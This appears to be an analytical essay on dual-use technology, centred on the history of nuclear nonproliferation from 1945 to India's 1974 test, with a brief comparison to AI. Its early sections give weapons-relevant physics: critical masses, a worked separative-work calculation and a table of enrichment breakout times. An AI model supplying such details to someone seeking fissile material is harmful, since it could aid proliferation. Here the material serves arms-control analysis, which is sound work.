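# Dual-use technologies sold as commercial products and later treated as security matters: nuclear energy, its successors and AI

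## What civilian and military nuclear programmes have in common

A dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military applications. The European Union's export rules define it similarly and include software and know-how, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. The American rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers, adds terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the military applications. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for anything built for a good purpose that others could use to cause harm. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, even in the narrower civilian and military sense. They argue that technologies differ in how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart and in how widely armies and economies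 depend on the technology.

Nuclear energy was first a weapon, then a commercial product, and then the subject of a security dispute. During the Second World War, the United States worked out how to extract plutonium from reactor fuel and used some of it in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Civilian uses came later, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts. John Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, makes the same point about uranium enrichment. From the 1950s, governments exported part of this weapons technology commercially, so the familiar picture of a peaceful industry that a few states later abused gets the order wrong.

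Companies sold AI chips and models to gamers, offices and the general public before governments started to treat them as security goods. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) contrasts AI, which has destructive potential and is widely diffused, with nuclear technology, which is hugely destructive but fairly securely under government control. Encryption followed the opposite path. For much of the twentieth century, governments guarded strong ciphers as instruments of war and espionage. Such ciphers now protect card payments and private messages, although "information security" remains a heading on the EU's control list.

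### Fission, and two ways to get the material

Nuclear power stations and atomic bombs both run on fission. When the nucleus of a fissile atom absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei and releases energy along with two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a reactor, operators keep this chain reaction steady, so that each fission causes on average one more. In a bomb, the reaction can double up to 80 times in a millionth of a second, enough to fission a kilogram of material and release the energy of 18,000 tons of TNT, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*.

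Most power reactors use water or graphite to slow neutrons down. Slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235, the fissile form of uranium, so the fuel can be dilute. A bomb depends on fast neutrons and needs concentrated material. It also needs a minimum amount, called the critical mass, to keep the reaction going despite the neutrons that escape through the surface. For a bare metal sphere, the critical mass is about 48 kg of uranium-235 or 10 kg of plutonium-239, according to the National Academies appendix *Physics and Technology of Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. A surrounding neutron reflector can roughly halve this mass, and using explosives to compress the metal to twice its normal density cuts it to a quarter.

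No naturally occurring material can be used directly to make a nuclear bomb. Producing usable material is the main technical barrier to building one, and there are two established ways to do it.

The uranium route is enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The two are chemically almost identical, so plants separate them by weight. They turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, where the slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon designers want 90 per cent or more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote nuclear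 energy and to check that states do not divert it to weapons, classes uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched, because below that level a bomb becomes impractically large.

Plutonium for weapons comes from reactors. Whatever a reactor's purpose, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. According to the National Academies, a large power reactor discharges 220 to 270 kg of plutonium a year, contained in highly radioactive spent fuel. Ten years after the fuel leaves the reactor, a person touching a fuel assembly would still receive, in about a minute and a half, a dose that kills half of those exposed to it. To recover the plutonium, workers behind heavy shielding use remote handling equipment to chop up the fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and separate the plutonium with solvents. Military and civilian plants have used virtually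 the same process, known as reprocessing.

The civilian and military routes diverge late. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either use, and the operator chooses how far to enrich it. For plutonium, the difference is in how people run the reactors. Those who want weapons take the fuel out early, which yields plutonium that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. Electricity companies leave the fuel in longer to get more saleable energy from it, and end up with a mixture that is only 50 to 60 per cent plutonium-239.

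Many in the nuclear industry once believed that the plutonium mixture from power reactors was useless in a bomb. This belief had some basis in physics, because the unwanted isotope plutonium-240 emits stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the explosives have finished compressing the metal, weakening the explosion. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials calculates that in a Nagasaki-type design even the earliest possible start would still give a yield of about 1,000 tons of TNT equivalent, and more modern designs hardly depend on the mixture at all. Reactor-grade plutonium is worse bomb material, but it is still usable. The plutonium route therefore becomes dangerous at the reprocessing plant. The steps after that, such as casting the metal core and building the explosive charges around it, have little civilian justification.

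Much of the world's separated plutonium came from civilian reprocessing. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), there were about 570 tonnes at the beginning of 2025. Of this, 430 tonnes were outside weapons use, most of it from civilian reprocessing and some of it military surplus. By contrast, about 1,100 of the roughly 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that had not yet been through a reactor were in weapons or available for them.

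### How much is enough for one bomb

The IAEA plans inspections using a unit called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists this as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, so they are not critical masses.

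A weapon can also be made with less material than the IAEA's values. The United States has declassified that 4 kg of plutonium is enough for a nuclear explosive. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. The IAEA has kept its values, which correspond to a first-generation bomb of the Nagasaki type. They are best read as a planning convention, and the times calculated below are too long if a state's designers are better than those of 1945.

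### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a weapon

The effort of enrichment has its own measure, separative work. It has to be more than a count of percentage points gained, because raising uranium from 0.7 to 4 per cent means removing a great deal of uranium-238, and raising it from 60 to 90 per cent means removing very little. The physicist Paul Dirac found the way round this in 1941, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains, by assigning a "value" to material at each concentration and counting the value that a machine adds. For a fraction x of uranium-235 the value function is

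V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

A plant takes in feed (mass F) and turns out product (P) and waste (W). Since no uranium disappears, MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) starts from two balances, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235 alone:

F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

Together they fix the feed, F = P (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W). The separative work is then the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

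S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F).

Separative work is measured in kilograms, also called separative work units. For a given type of plant, it is proportional to the machinery and energy that the enrichment requires.

Suppose the aim is 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, with 0.3 per cent left in the waste. The feed is (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, so the waste is 217 kg. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Hence

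S = 1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 units,

with unrounded figures. The National Academies' own example, for the slightly higher level of 93 per cent, comes to 200.

If the operator pauses at 4 per cent, two-thirds of the total work is already done. Making that final kilogram takes 24.2 kg of uranium at 4 per cent, and by the same formula, producing those 24.2 kg takes 128 units of work. The table repeats the calculation for other stopping points. Its last column shows how long the remaining work would take a hypothetical plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year to produce one significant quantity, which is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 per cent.

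| Starting material | Needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of total | Time left to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 218 kg | 0 | 0 | 13 months |
| 4% | 24.2 kg | 128 units | 66% | 4 months |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 98% | 9 days |

The second column explains the fourth. By the time the uranium reaches 4 per cent, the plant has discarded 194 of the 217 kg it will discard in total. At 60 per cent, it has only half a kilogram left to remove.

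The scale of an enrichment plant matters as much as the level to which it enriches uranium. The National Academies estimate that a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 144,000 units of separative work a year for its fuel. The hypothetical plant above could supply roughly a thirtieth of that, so it would be nearly useless to an electricity company. Starting from natural uranium, however, it could produce a bomb's worth in little over a year. A plant big enough to fuel that reactor could produce about 27 significant quantities in the same period.

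These times are idealised and cover only the production of the material. They assume that the machines are ready to run at the higher enrichment levels on the first day, which shortens the estimates. They also hold the waste at 0.3 per cent uranium-235 throughout, which lengthens them, because an operator with plenty of feed could leave more uranium-235 behind and finish sooner. After enrichment, the bomb-maker must turn the gas into metal parts, for which the IAEA allows one to three weeks if the equipment is ready and tested, and then assemble the device. Still, the more enriched the starting stock, the less time is needed. A stock at 4 per cent gives other governments months to notice a dash for weapons and respond. With a stock at 60 per cent, the enrichment could be over between one monthly inspection and the next. About 42 kg at that level is enough for one significant quantity. Iran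 had an estimated 440.9 kg at up to 60 per cent in June 2025, a figure that inspectors have since been unable to check, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports.

### Latency, and the two main instruments of control

Specialists use the word latency for how close a state is to being able to build a nuclear weapon, whether or not it intends to. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) classes a state as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. It finds that 32 states have met this test at some point, while only ten have obtained nuclear weapons. The test is good for counting states, but it groups together some that the table above would place months apart, because states with identical plants can hold very different stocks of nuclear material.

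The ability to produce material for nuclear weapons does not show that a government wants them. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than five thousand significant quantities, though most of it is stored in Britain and France, and it has no nuclear weapons. A government may also want its own enrichment plant for commercial reasons. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes countries considering their own plants as a hedge against supply shocks following the invasion of Ukraine. But a plant built for commercial reasons reduces the time needed to make a bomb as much as one built for military reasons.

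Governments have relied on two main instruments to manage this. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Most states accept them under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which they renounce nuclear weapons and keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking its uranium and enriching it further, but they can raise the risk of early discovery. The IAEA itself says that absolute assurance is impossible.

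Export controls apply earlier, before a country has the plant. Exporters need government permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states, keeps one list of items designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and reprocessing plants, and another of ordinary industrial equipment that could make a major contribution to a bomb. The EU's main list includes nuclear materials, electronics, computers, lasers and aircraft parts. The EU also requires a licence for an unlisted dual-use item if the buyer intends it for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

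## From a plan for international ownership to the export of reactors, 1945 to 1968

In March 1946 five American consultants told the State Department that inspection alone could not keep national nuclear programmes peaceful. They proposed that an international authority own the mines and plants. Ten years later the United States was helping other countries acquire reactors in return for the right to inspect them and a promise not to make weapons. Nobody had refuted the consultants, but the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, and American officials had begun to worry about a different danger.

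The consultants worked for a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was the group's physicist, and the other three members were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They had about seven weeks and began by trying to design an inspection system.

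### Why inspection would not be enough

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from the fact that peaceful and military work follow the same path for much of the way. If governments merely agree not to make bombs, each has only the others' word that they are complying. Because a bomb is most devastating as a surprise, each government has reason to doubt the others, and fear could lead it to start a secret programme as easily as ambition could.

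The consultants found that inspection, the obvious remedy, would have to cover every stage from the ore to the weapon, along every possible route, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. Inspectors would have to know each plant as well as its operators did. An agency that only inspected would fall behind the science, and its staff could not search intelligently for a type of factory they had never heard of.

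Inspection would also need many people, by one estimate 300 to guard a single gaseous diffusion plant, the kind at Oak Ridge that enriched uranium by forcing gas through porous barriers. Inspectors would have to question staff of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anybody else would. They doubted that able engineers would want the job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined the prohibition squads. Worst of all, an inspector would be challenging the host government's honesty in front of its own citizens with every question. The worry about recruits looks weaker now, since capable people did later go to work for the IAEA, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

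The consultants kept inspection in their plan but proposed to make it manageable by changing what was illegal. If governments may mine uranium for peaceful purposes only, an inspector who finds a mine must work out what the owner intends to do with the ore. If only an international body may mine uranium, any other mine is itself a violation, a "red light", and inspectors don't have to wait for evidence of misuse. The same applies to reactors that make plutonium. Barnard and colleagues argued that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to tell whether a lawful one is serving an unlawful end.

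The scheme depended on controlling two raw materials, uranium and thorium. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of either seemed to occur only in special geological conditions. The consultants conceded that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron.

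### Which activities the consultants called dangerous

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity "dangerous" if it solved, or could solve after minor changes to the plant, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. The definition covered uranium mining and refining, enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors, plutonium separation and research on atomic explosives. The report proposed giving an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations a monopoly of all these activities.

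Everything else could stay in national or private hands, much of it under licence. Radioactive tracers for medicine and research were plainly safe, as were small research reactors, which held and produced too little material to matter. Power reactors were a marginal case. The consultants would allow them if they ran on "denatured" fuel, meaning fissile material that the authority had mixed with another isotope of the same element, which chemistry alone could not remove. The reactors would also have to contain no uranium or thorium from which new fissile material could form. A government that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Only the authority's own, more dangerous reactors could produce this fuel, and they would also produce a great deal of power. Barnard and colleagues estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would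 require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so about half of any large nuclear power industry would be an international monopoly.

The authority would do its own research, partly to attract good scientists and partly so that its staff would be the first to learn of a new route to the bomb. Its engineers would inspect licensed reactors while visiting to give advice. If they suspected a secret plant somewhere they had no right to enter, they might take their evidence to the International Court and ask it to request access.

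The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be no more than a token defence against a government that seized the authority's plants on its territory. They proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that a government that seized the ones on its own soil would find its rivals with similar facilities on theirs. This is deterrence by latency, in the terms of the previous section. Under the plan, no state would have had a bomb, but several would have been close to being able to build one.

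The plan's weakest technical point was denaturing. Newspapers took it to mean that chemists could make fissile material harmless, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called together twelve of the project's scientists to correct the impression. In a statement that appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they estimated that it would take one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. They thought it unwise to count on even one year unless other governments could be reasonably sure that no such plant already existed. Denaturing now looks weaker still, because reactor-grade plutonium turned out to be usable in bombs and centrifuges can quickly undo the dilution of uranium. The consultants would have had to reclassify power reactors that burn plutonium as dangerous. They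 had expected the division between safe and dangerous activities to change, and had given the authority the task of revising it.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with many friends in Congress, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority and most of the reasoning behind it. It added penalties, as certain and immediate as possible, for any state that held a bomb or separated the material for one, seized one of the authority's plants, obstructed its work, or ran a dangerous project without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto these penalties. He argued that a government that seized an international plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret,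 which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working.

Some changes were less conspicuous. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Baruch shifted mining and refining towards private industry and insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first. The Americans would learn where the Soviet uranium was while giving up almost nothing, and could still withdraw. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its science and the size of its ore deposits, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

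Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order of the steps. Governments would first outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws against violations within six, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The veto would stay. The United States would therefore disarm at the start, with little evidence of what the Soviet Union was doing. In July, Gromyko told a committee of the commission that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, which the American consultants would have agreed with, and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

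The Soviet position moved a little. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote home in October that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center and based on research in Stalin's papers, shows that by November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. At the end of December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

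Baruch's critics have blamed the plan's failure on his stand on the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought that stand pointless, because once a government had broken the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. On this account, Baruch started a dispute over something of no strategic value and then could not back down because he had persuaded the American public that it was vital.

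The Soviet evidence suggests that a more tactful negotiator would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either. American support was also weak. The United States was bringing its armies home and relying on the bomb to protect Europe, and according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, it would not give up that deterrent without adequate controls. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and good uranium ore it needed to catch up soon.

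Zaidi and Dafoe add an obstacle that would have remained even with goodwill. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed things that Moscow regarded as vital to Soviet security. Any sequence of steps would also have favoured one side, because only the United States had bombs. They conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. That seems right, although they had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side. The failure is weak evidence about whether international ownership would have worked, since no government ever tried it.

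### The fuel bank

After the Soviet test of 1949, *NSC 68*, a 1950 strategy paper from the National Security Council, assumed that the Soviet Union would attack once it could destroy the 100 largest American cities in a single blow. If half its bombs reached their targets, it would need 200, which the paper expected it to have by the middle of 1954. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes strongly critical of the policy, traces President Eisenhower's idea for an international bank of fissile material to this calculation. He thought of it in August 1953, the month in which the Soviet Union tested a much more powerful bomb. Both powers would contribute to the bank, which his officials privately called "Baruch by the backdoor". The United States had far more material and could spare it, while the Soviet Union would have less left for weapons.

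In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed an international agency to store contributed nuclear material. The agency would allocate it to medicine, agriculture and above all electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". He thought a great virtue of the plan was that governments could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to agree on worldwide inspection.

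Eisenhower had asked Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, how to protect the fissile material deposited in the bank. Strauss suggested dissolving it in so much liquid that a thief would have to steal a supertanker's worth to make one bomb. But the reactors that the agency was supposed to promote would also make new plutonium wherever they ran, and nobody had worked out who would look after it.

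In talks in 1954, Soviet diplomats asked how the United States could expect to limit the spread of weapons by supplying other countries with reactors that made plutonium. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised the question that spring with the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who had no good answer. Dulles's adviser on atomic affairs, Gerard Smith, later recalled having to explain to him that Molotov was better informed than he was. The objection was sound, though the Soviet government had its own reasons for raising difficulties.

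### Reactors, training and publicity

American law at first blocked exports. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had given the government a monopoly of fissile material and barred it from sharing industrial know-how with other countries until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Congress replaced the Act in August 1954. The new Act let private companies own and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Section 123 allowed the government to supply reactors, fuel and information to any country that signed an agreement for co-operation and guaranteed not to use them for weapons or any other military purpose.

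Turkey signed the first of these agreements in 1955, and by the early 1960s there were about forty, including one with Iran. A typical early agreement covered a research reactor. The United States leased the partner up to 6 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, took back the used fuel and kept the right to inspect. It also offered to pay half the cost of the reactor, up to 350,000 dollars. This fuel limit was cautious, since 6 kg is less than a tenth of a significant quantity at such low enrichment. But American suppliers later shipped highly enriched fuel to many research reactors abroad.

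The partners received training and technical information as well as fuel. American planners reasoned that a country needed trained people before it could realistically build a power reactor, and that a research reactor was the place to train them. The Argonne laboratory near Chicago opened a school for foreign engineers in 1955, and the Atomic Energy Commission sent libraries of technical reports abroad. In August of that year, scientists from more than seventy countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Governments had declassified a great deal of work for it. The Americans brought a working reactor, and the French went further by explaining how to extract plutonium from spent fuel. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* treats that disclosure as a turning point, after which the exchange of information also helped states trying to make weapons.

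In retrospect, research reactors look riskier than they did in 1946, when the consultants classed them as safe. The consultants judged them by the material in each reactor, and for small reactors that judgment was right. But they also assumed that only the authority could build enrichment or reprocessing plants. By 1955 no authority existed, and people trained on research reactors could go on to build such plants in their own countries.

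Public claims about nuclear power went well beyond what the engineering could yet deliver. In September 1954 Strauss told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He was talking about the next generation, and some of his defenders think he meant fusion, but the phrase became associated with the reactors of the day. His colleagues were more cautious in private. Eisenhower doubted that nuclear power would be economical within a decade. One official, in a Department of State file on policy towards the IAEA, expected "some disillusionment in the world" when the American plans came out. He proposed that the United States build an experimental power reactor with the agency's members, partly because it would tend to prove the American claim that nuclear power was not yet economical.

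### Why the United States exported anyway

Some of the motives had nothing to do with electricity. Eisenhower's advisers expected the offer to be so attractive to poor countries that staying out would do the Soviet Union serious political harm. But the Soviet Union could also outbid the United States. It connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in June 1954, and early the next year it offered nuclear help to China and its allies in eastern Europe. In 1956 Britain opened Calder Hall, a power station that also made plutonium for British bombs. American manufacturers wanted foreign orders because the United States had plenty of cheap coal and gas, while fuel cost more in Europe and Japan. Many scientists and officials also sincerely believed that reactors would bring power to places without coal and that isotopes would transform medicine and farming, and isotopes did become useful almost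 everywhere.

Supporters of the policy could argue that denial had already failed. The United States had cut off even Britain, its wartime partner, in 1946, yet both Britain and the Soviet Union had tested bombs by the end of 1952. The basic science was public, and Eisenhower told the General Assembly that the knowledge several nations now had would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". Supporters could add that if American companies did not export reactors, British, Canadian, French or Soviet suppliers would, perhaps without conditions. A customer who depended on American fuel had at least made a promise, admitted inspectors and acquired something to lose.

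This is a good argument for selling research reactors and low-enriched fuel with conditions attached, but a much weaker one for releasing the chemistry of plutonium separation. A determined and well-equipped state would have worked out that chemistry for itself, as the Soviet Union had, with some help from spies. But the papers published at the Geneva conference saved time for states with fewer chemists, and the suppliers got no promise in return. The claim that the knowledge was already out is also partly circular, since governments had chosen to publish some of it. A later section takes up the statistical question of how much the exports affected the spread of weapons.

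### What officials warned

By 1955 the warning was circulating, with cost estimates, among officials in Washington who, like Smith, dealt with atomic affairs. Any reasonably industrialised country could learn from the open literature how to build, for around half a million dollars, a plant that would separate about 20 kg of plutonium a year, or two and a half significant quantities. For another 10 to 15 million dollars it could build a natural-uranium reactor to supply the plant. On this reasoning, the spread of reactors and plutonium separation was a greater danger than the material that the United States gave away, and the countries that might become able to build weapons included the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina.

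Robert Bowie, who directed policy planning at the State Department, led a study that revived something like the consultants' 1946 idea. His staff proposed that the new international agency run multinational fuel centres, so that developing countries would not need to enrich uranium or separate plutonium themselves. The agency did not yet exist and only four countries then knew how to do either, so this was probably the last time that so few governments would have had to agree.

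In June 1957 the American intelligence agencies produced their first full estimate of nuclear proliferation, with the CIA directing the drafting. They judged that about ten more countries could make at least a few nuclear weapons within a decade from their own resources. Congress held hearings on safeguards in 1957 and 1958. According to *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program*, witnesses established that inspectors would probably detect a diversion only after it had happened, and that up to 10 per cent of fuel production could go unaccounted for even under strict inspection.

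According to the lecture notes, the government carried on because it was guarding against the wrong danger. Officials who feared a Soviet arsenal of hundreds of bombs could tolerate the diversion of material for a few elsewhere. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, admitted at the United Nations that even under the most effective controls, a government might secretly divert enough material for 20, 40 or even 50 large bombs. He thought this tolerable because the great powers' remaining weapons would deter anyone from using them. But James Wadsworth, who negotiated the statute of the IAEA for the United States, said publicly in 1956 that a single extra weapon could set off a nuclear war. The notes' explanation fits what Stassen and Dulles said in public, but it probably leaves out a simpler reason, which is that power reactors seemed a long way off and the goodwill was available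 immediately.

A second major estimate followed in June 1963. By then France had tested a bomb, and the analysts thought that up to eight other countries had the resources to acquire a working nuclear force within ten years. They expected China to go ahead, and Israel too unless outsiders stopped it. President Kennedy had spoken that March of a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The analysts' count of capable countries was reasonable, and they were more careful than Kennedy about how many would build a bomb. China tested one in 1964, and Israel is believed to have had one by the late 1960s. Sweden, West Germany and Japan, which were at least as able, never built one. The estimates were best at measuring latency, meaning a country's ability to build a bomb, which the export programme was increasing.

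### An agency with two jobs

Twelve governments negotiated the statute of the IAEA in Washington in early 1956. Wadsworth tried to close the gap that Molotov had pointed out by proposing that countries that received help with power reactors hand over their used fuel, with the plutonium in it, for the agency to keep. India objected that safeguards would bind the countries that needed help but not those that already had weapons and plants of their own. The Soviet Union, which wanted influence in the developing world and did not want the United States to dominate the new agency, sided with India. The talks stalled, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way. Under the compromise, countries could keep the plutonium they needed for peaceful work under safeguards, and the IAEA could require them to deposit any surplus, a power it has never put to real use.

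The IAEA's statute took effect in July 1957. The agency was to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody used its assistance for a military purpose. Critics see a conflict of interest in one body promoting a technology and policing the countries that adopt it. The consultants of 1946 had wanted one body to do both jobs because they thought people who build plants make better inspectors. But the authority they proposed would have owned the plants, whereas the IAEA was left to advise and inspect programmes that belonged to governments.

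The International Atomic Energy Agency supplied little nuclear fuel itself. The United States and the Soviet Union found it more useful to supply their friends directly, so most fuel and equipment went abroad under bilateral agreements, and the agency had little to inspect in its first years. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only reactors of modest size, and only where a country had received the agency's help or had agreed to inspections. A government could therefore accept inspectors at one reactor and run another without them.

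### The bargain of 1968

Ireland had been asking the United Nations since 1958 for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, worried about a West German bomb or about China, came to want one too, and together they wrote most of the text. The countries that were to forgo nuclear weapons wanted something in return. The resulting Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

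The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, of which there were five, not to pass nuclear weapons to others or help them make any. All other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, which went well beyond the earlier rules for individual plants. Suppliers could export only under safeguards. In exchange, Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the parties agreed to help one another with equipment, materials and information. Article VI committed all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would take industrial secrets and that inspections would burden only their companies, so the United States and Britain offered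 to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA as well.

Set beside the list of 1946, the treaty put nearly every activity that the consultants had called dangerous back into national hands.

| Activity | Barnard and colleagues, 1946 | Non-weapon states under the NPT, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | International authority only | National |
| Enrichment | International authority only | National, under safeguards |
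| Making and separating plutonium | International authority only | National, under safeguards |
| Research reactors | National, under licence | National, under safeguards |
| Manufacture of nuclear explosives | Forbidden to nations | Forbidden |

The treaty does not name enrichment or reprocessing. Article IV makes the right to peaceful use subject to the promise not to seek weapons, and governments have argued ever since about what that right covers. Many developing countries hold that a state that complies with the treaty may build any plant for a peaceful purpose. American officials have at times replied that a general right to nuclear energy does not include every step in making the fuel. The text supports the first reading better, since its drafters knew what an enrichment plant was and did not exclude it. The same question underlies the dispute with Iran.

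The consultants' plan relied mainly on making a government's enrichment plant illegal in itself, so that finding one was enough to prove a violation. The NPT allows a declared enrichment plant if its purpose is peaceful, and the consultants had thought purpose was what inspectors were least able to judge. A government can build the plant, accumulate low-enriched uranium under inspection, and then withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice. But the treaty won the agreement of both superpowers and, in time, of almost every state, which the consultants' plan never did. It had to accommodate programmes that already existed, many of them with American help, and no government with an enrichment plant in 1968 was offering to give it to the United Nations.

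India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it. It objected that the treaty imposed no definite obligations on the five countries that had the bomb. By then India had a research reactor from Canada, heavy water from the United States, and a reprocessing plant of its own.

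## India's 1974 test and the suppliers' change of course, 1974 to 1981

On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, and its contracts with the suppliers did not clearly prohibit such explosions. Within a year the main exporting governments were meeting in secret to discuss what they should stop selling.

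### What India had promised

The reactor, CIRUS, started up in July 1960 at Trombay, near Mumbai. It cost about 17 million dollars, of which Canada paid 9.5 million as development aid, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a campaigning account. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, slows neutrons but absorbs very few of them. A reactor that uses it can therefore run on natural uranium, so its owner needs no enriched fuel from abroad. The low absorption also leaves more neutrons to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Indian staff irradiated the fuel in CIRUS and extracted the plutonium in their own reprocessing plant on the same site.

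Canada sold the reactor before IAEA safeguards existed. An American official's note in the National Security Archive, a document collection at George Washington University, describes the terms Canada obtained instead. India could offer Canada as much plutonium as 100 Canadian fuel elements had produced, at a fair market price. Canada had first refusal on any plutonium India did not want to keep. Nobody could tell which fuel elements a given batch of plutonium had come from. The official concluded that the Canadians had no safeguards.

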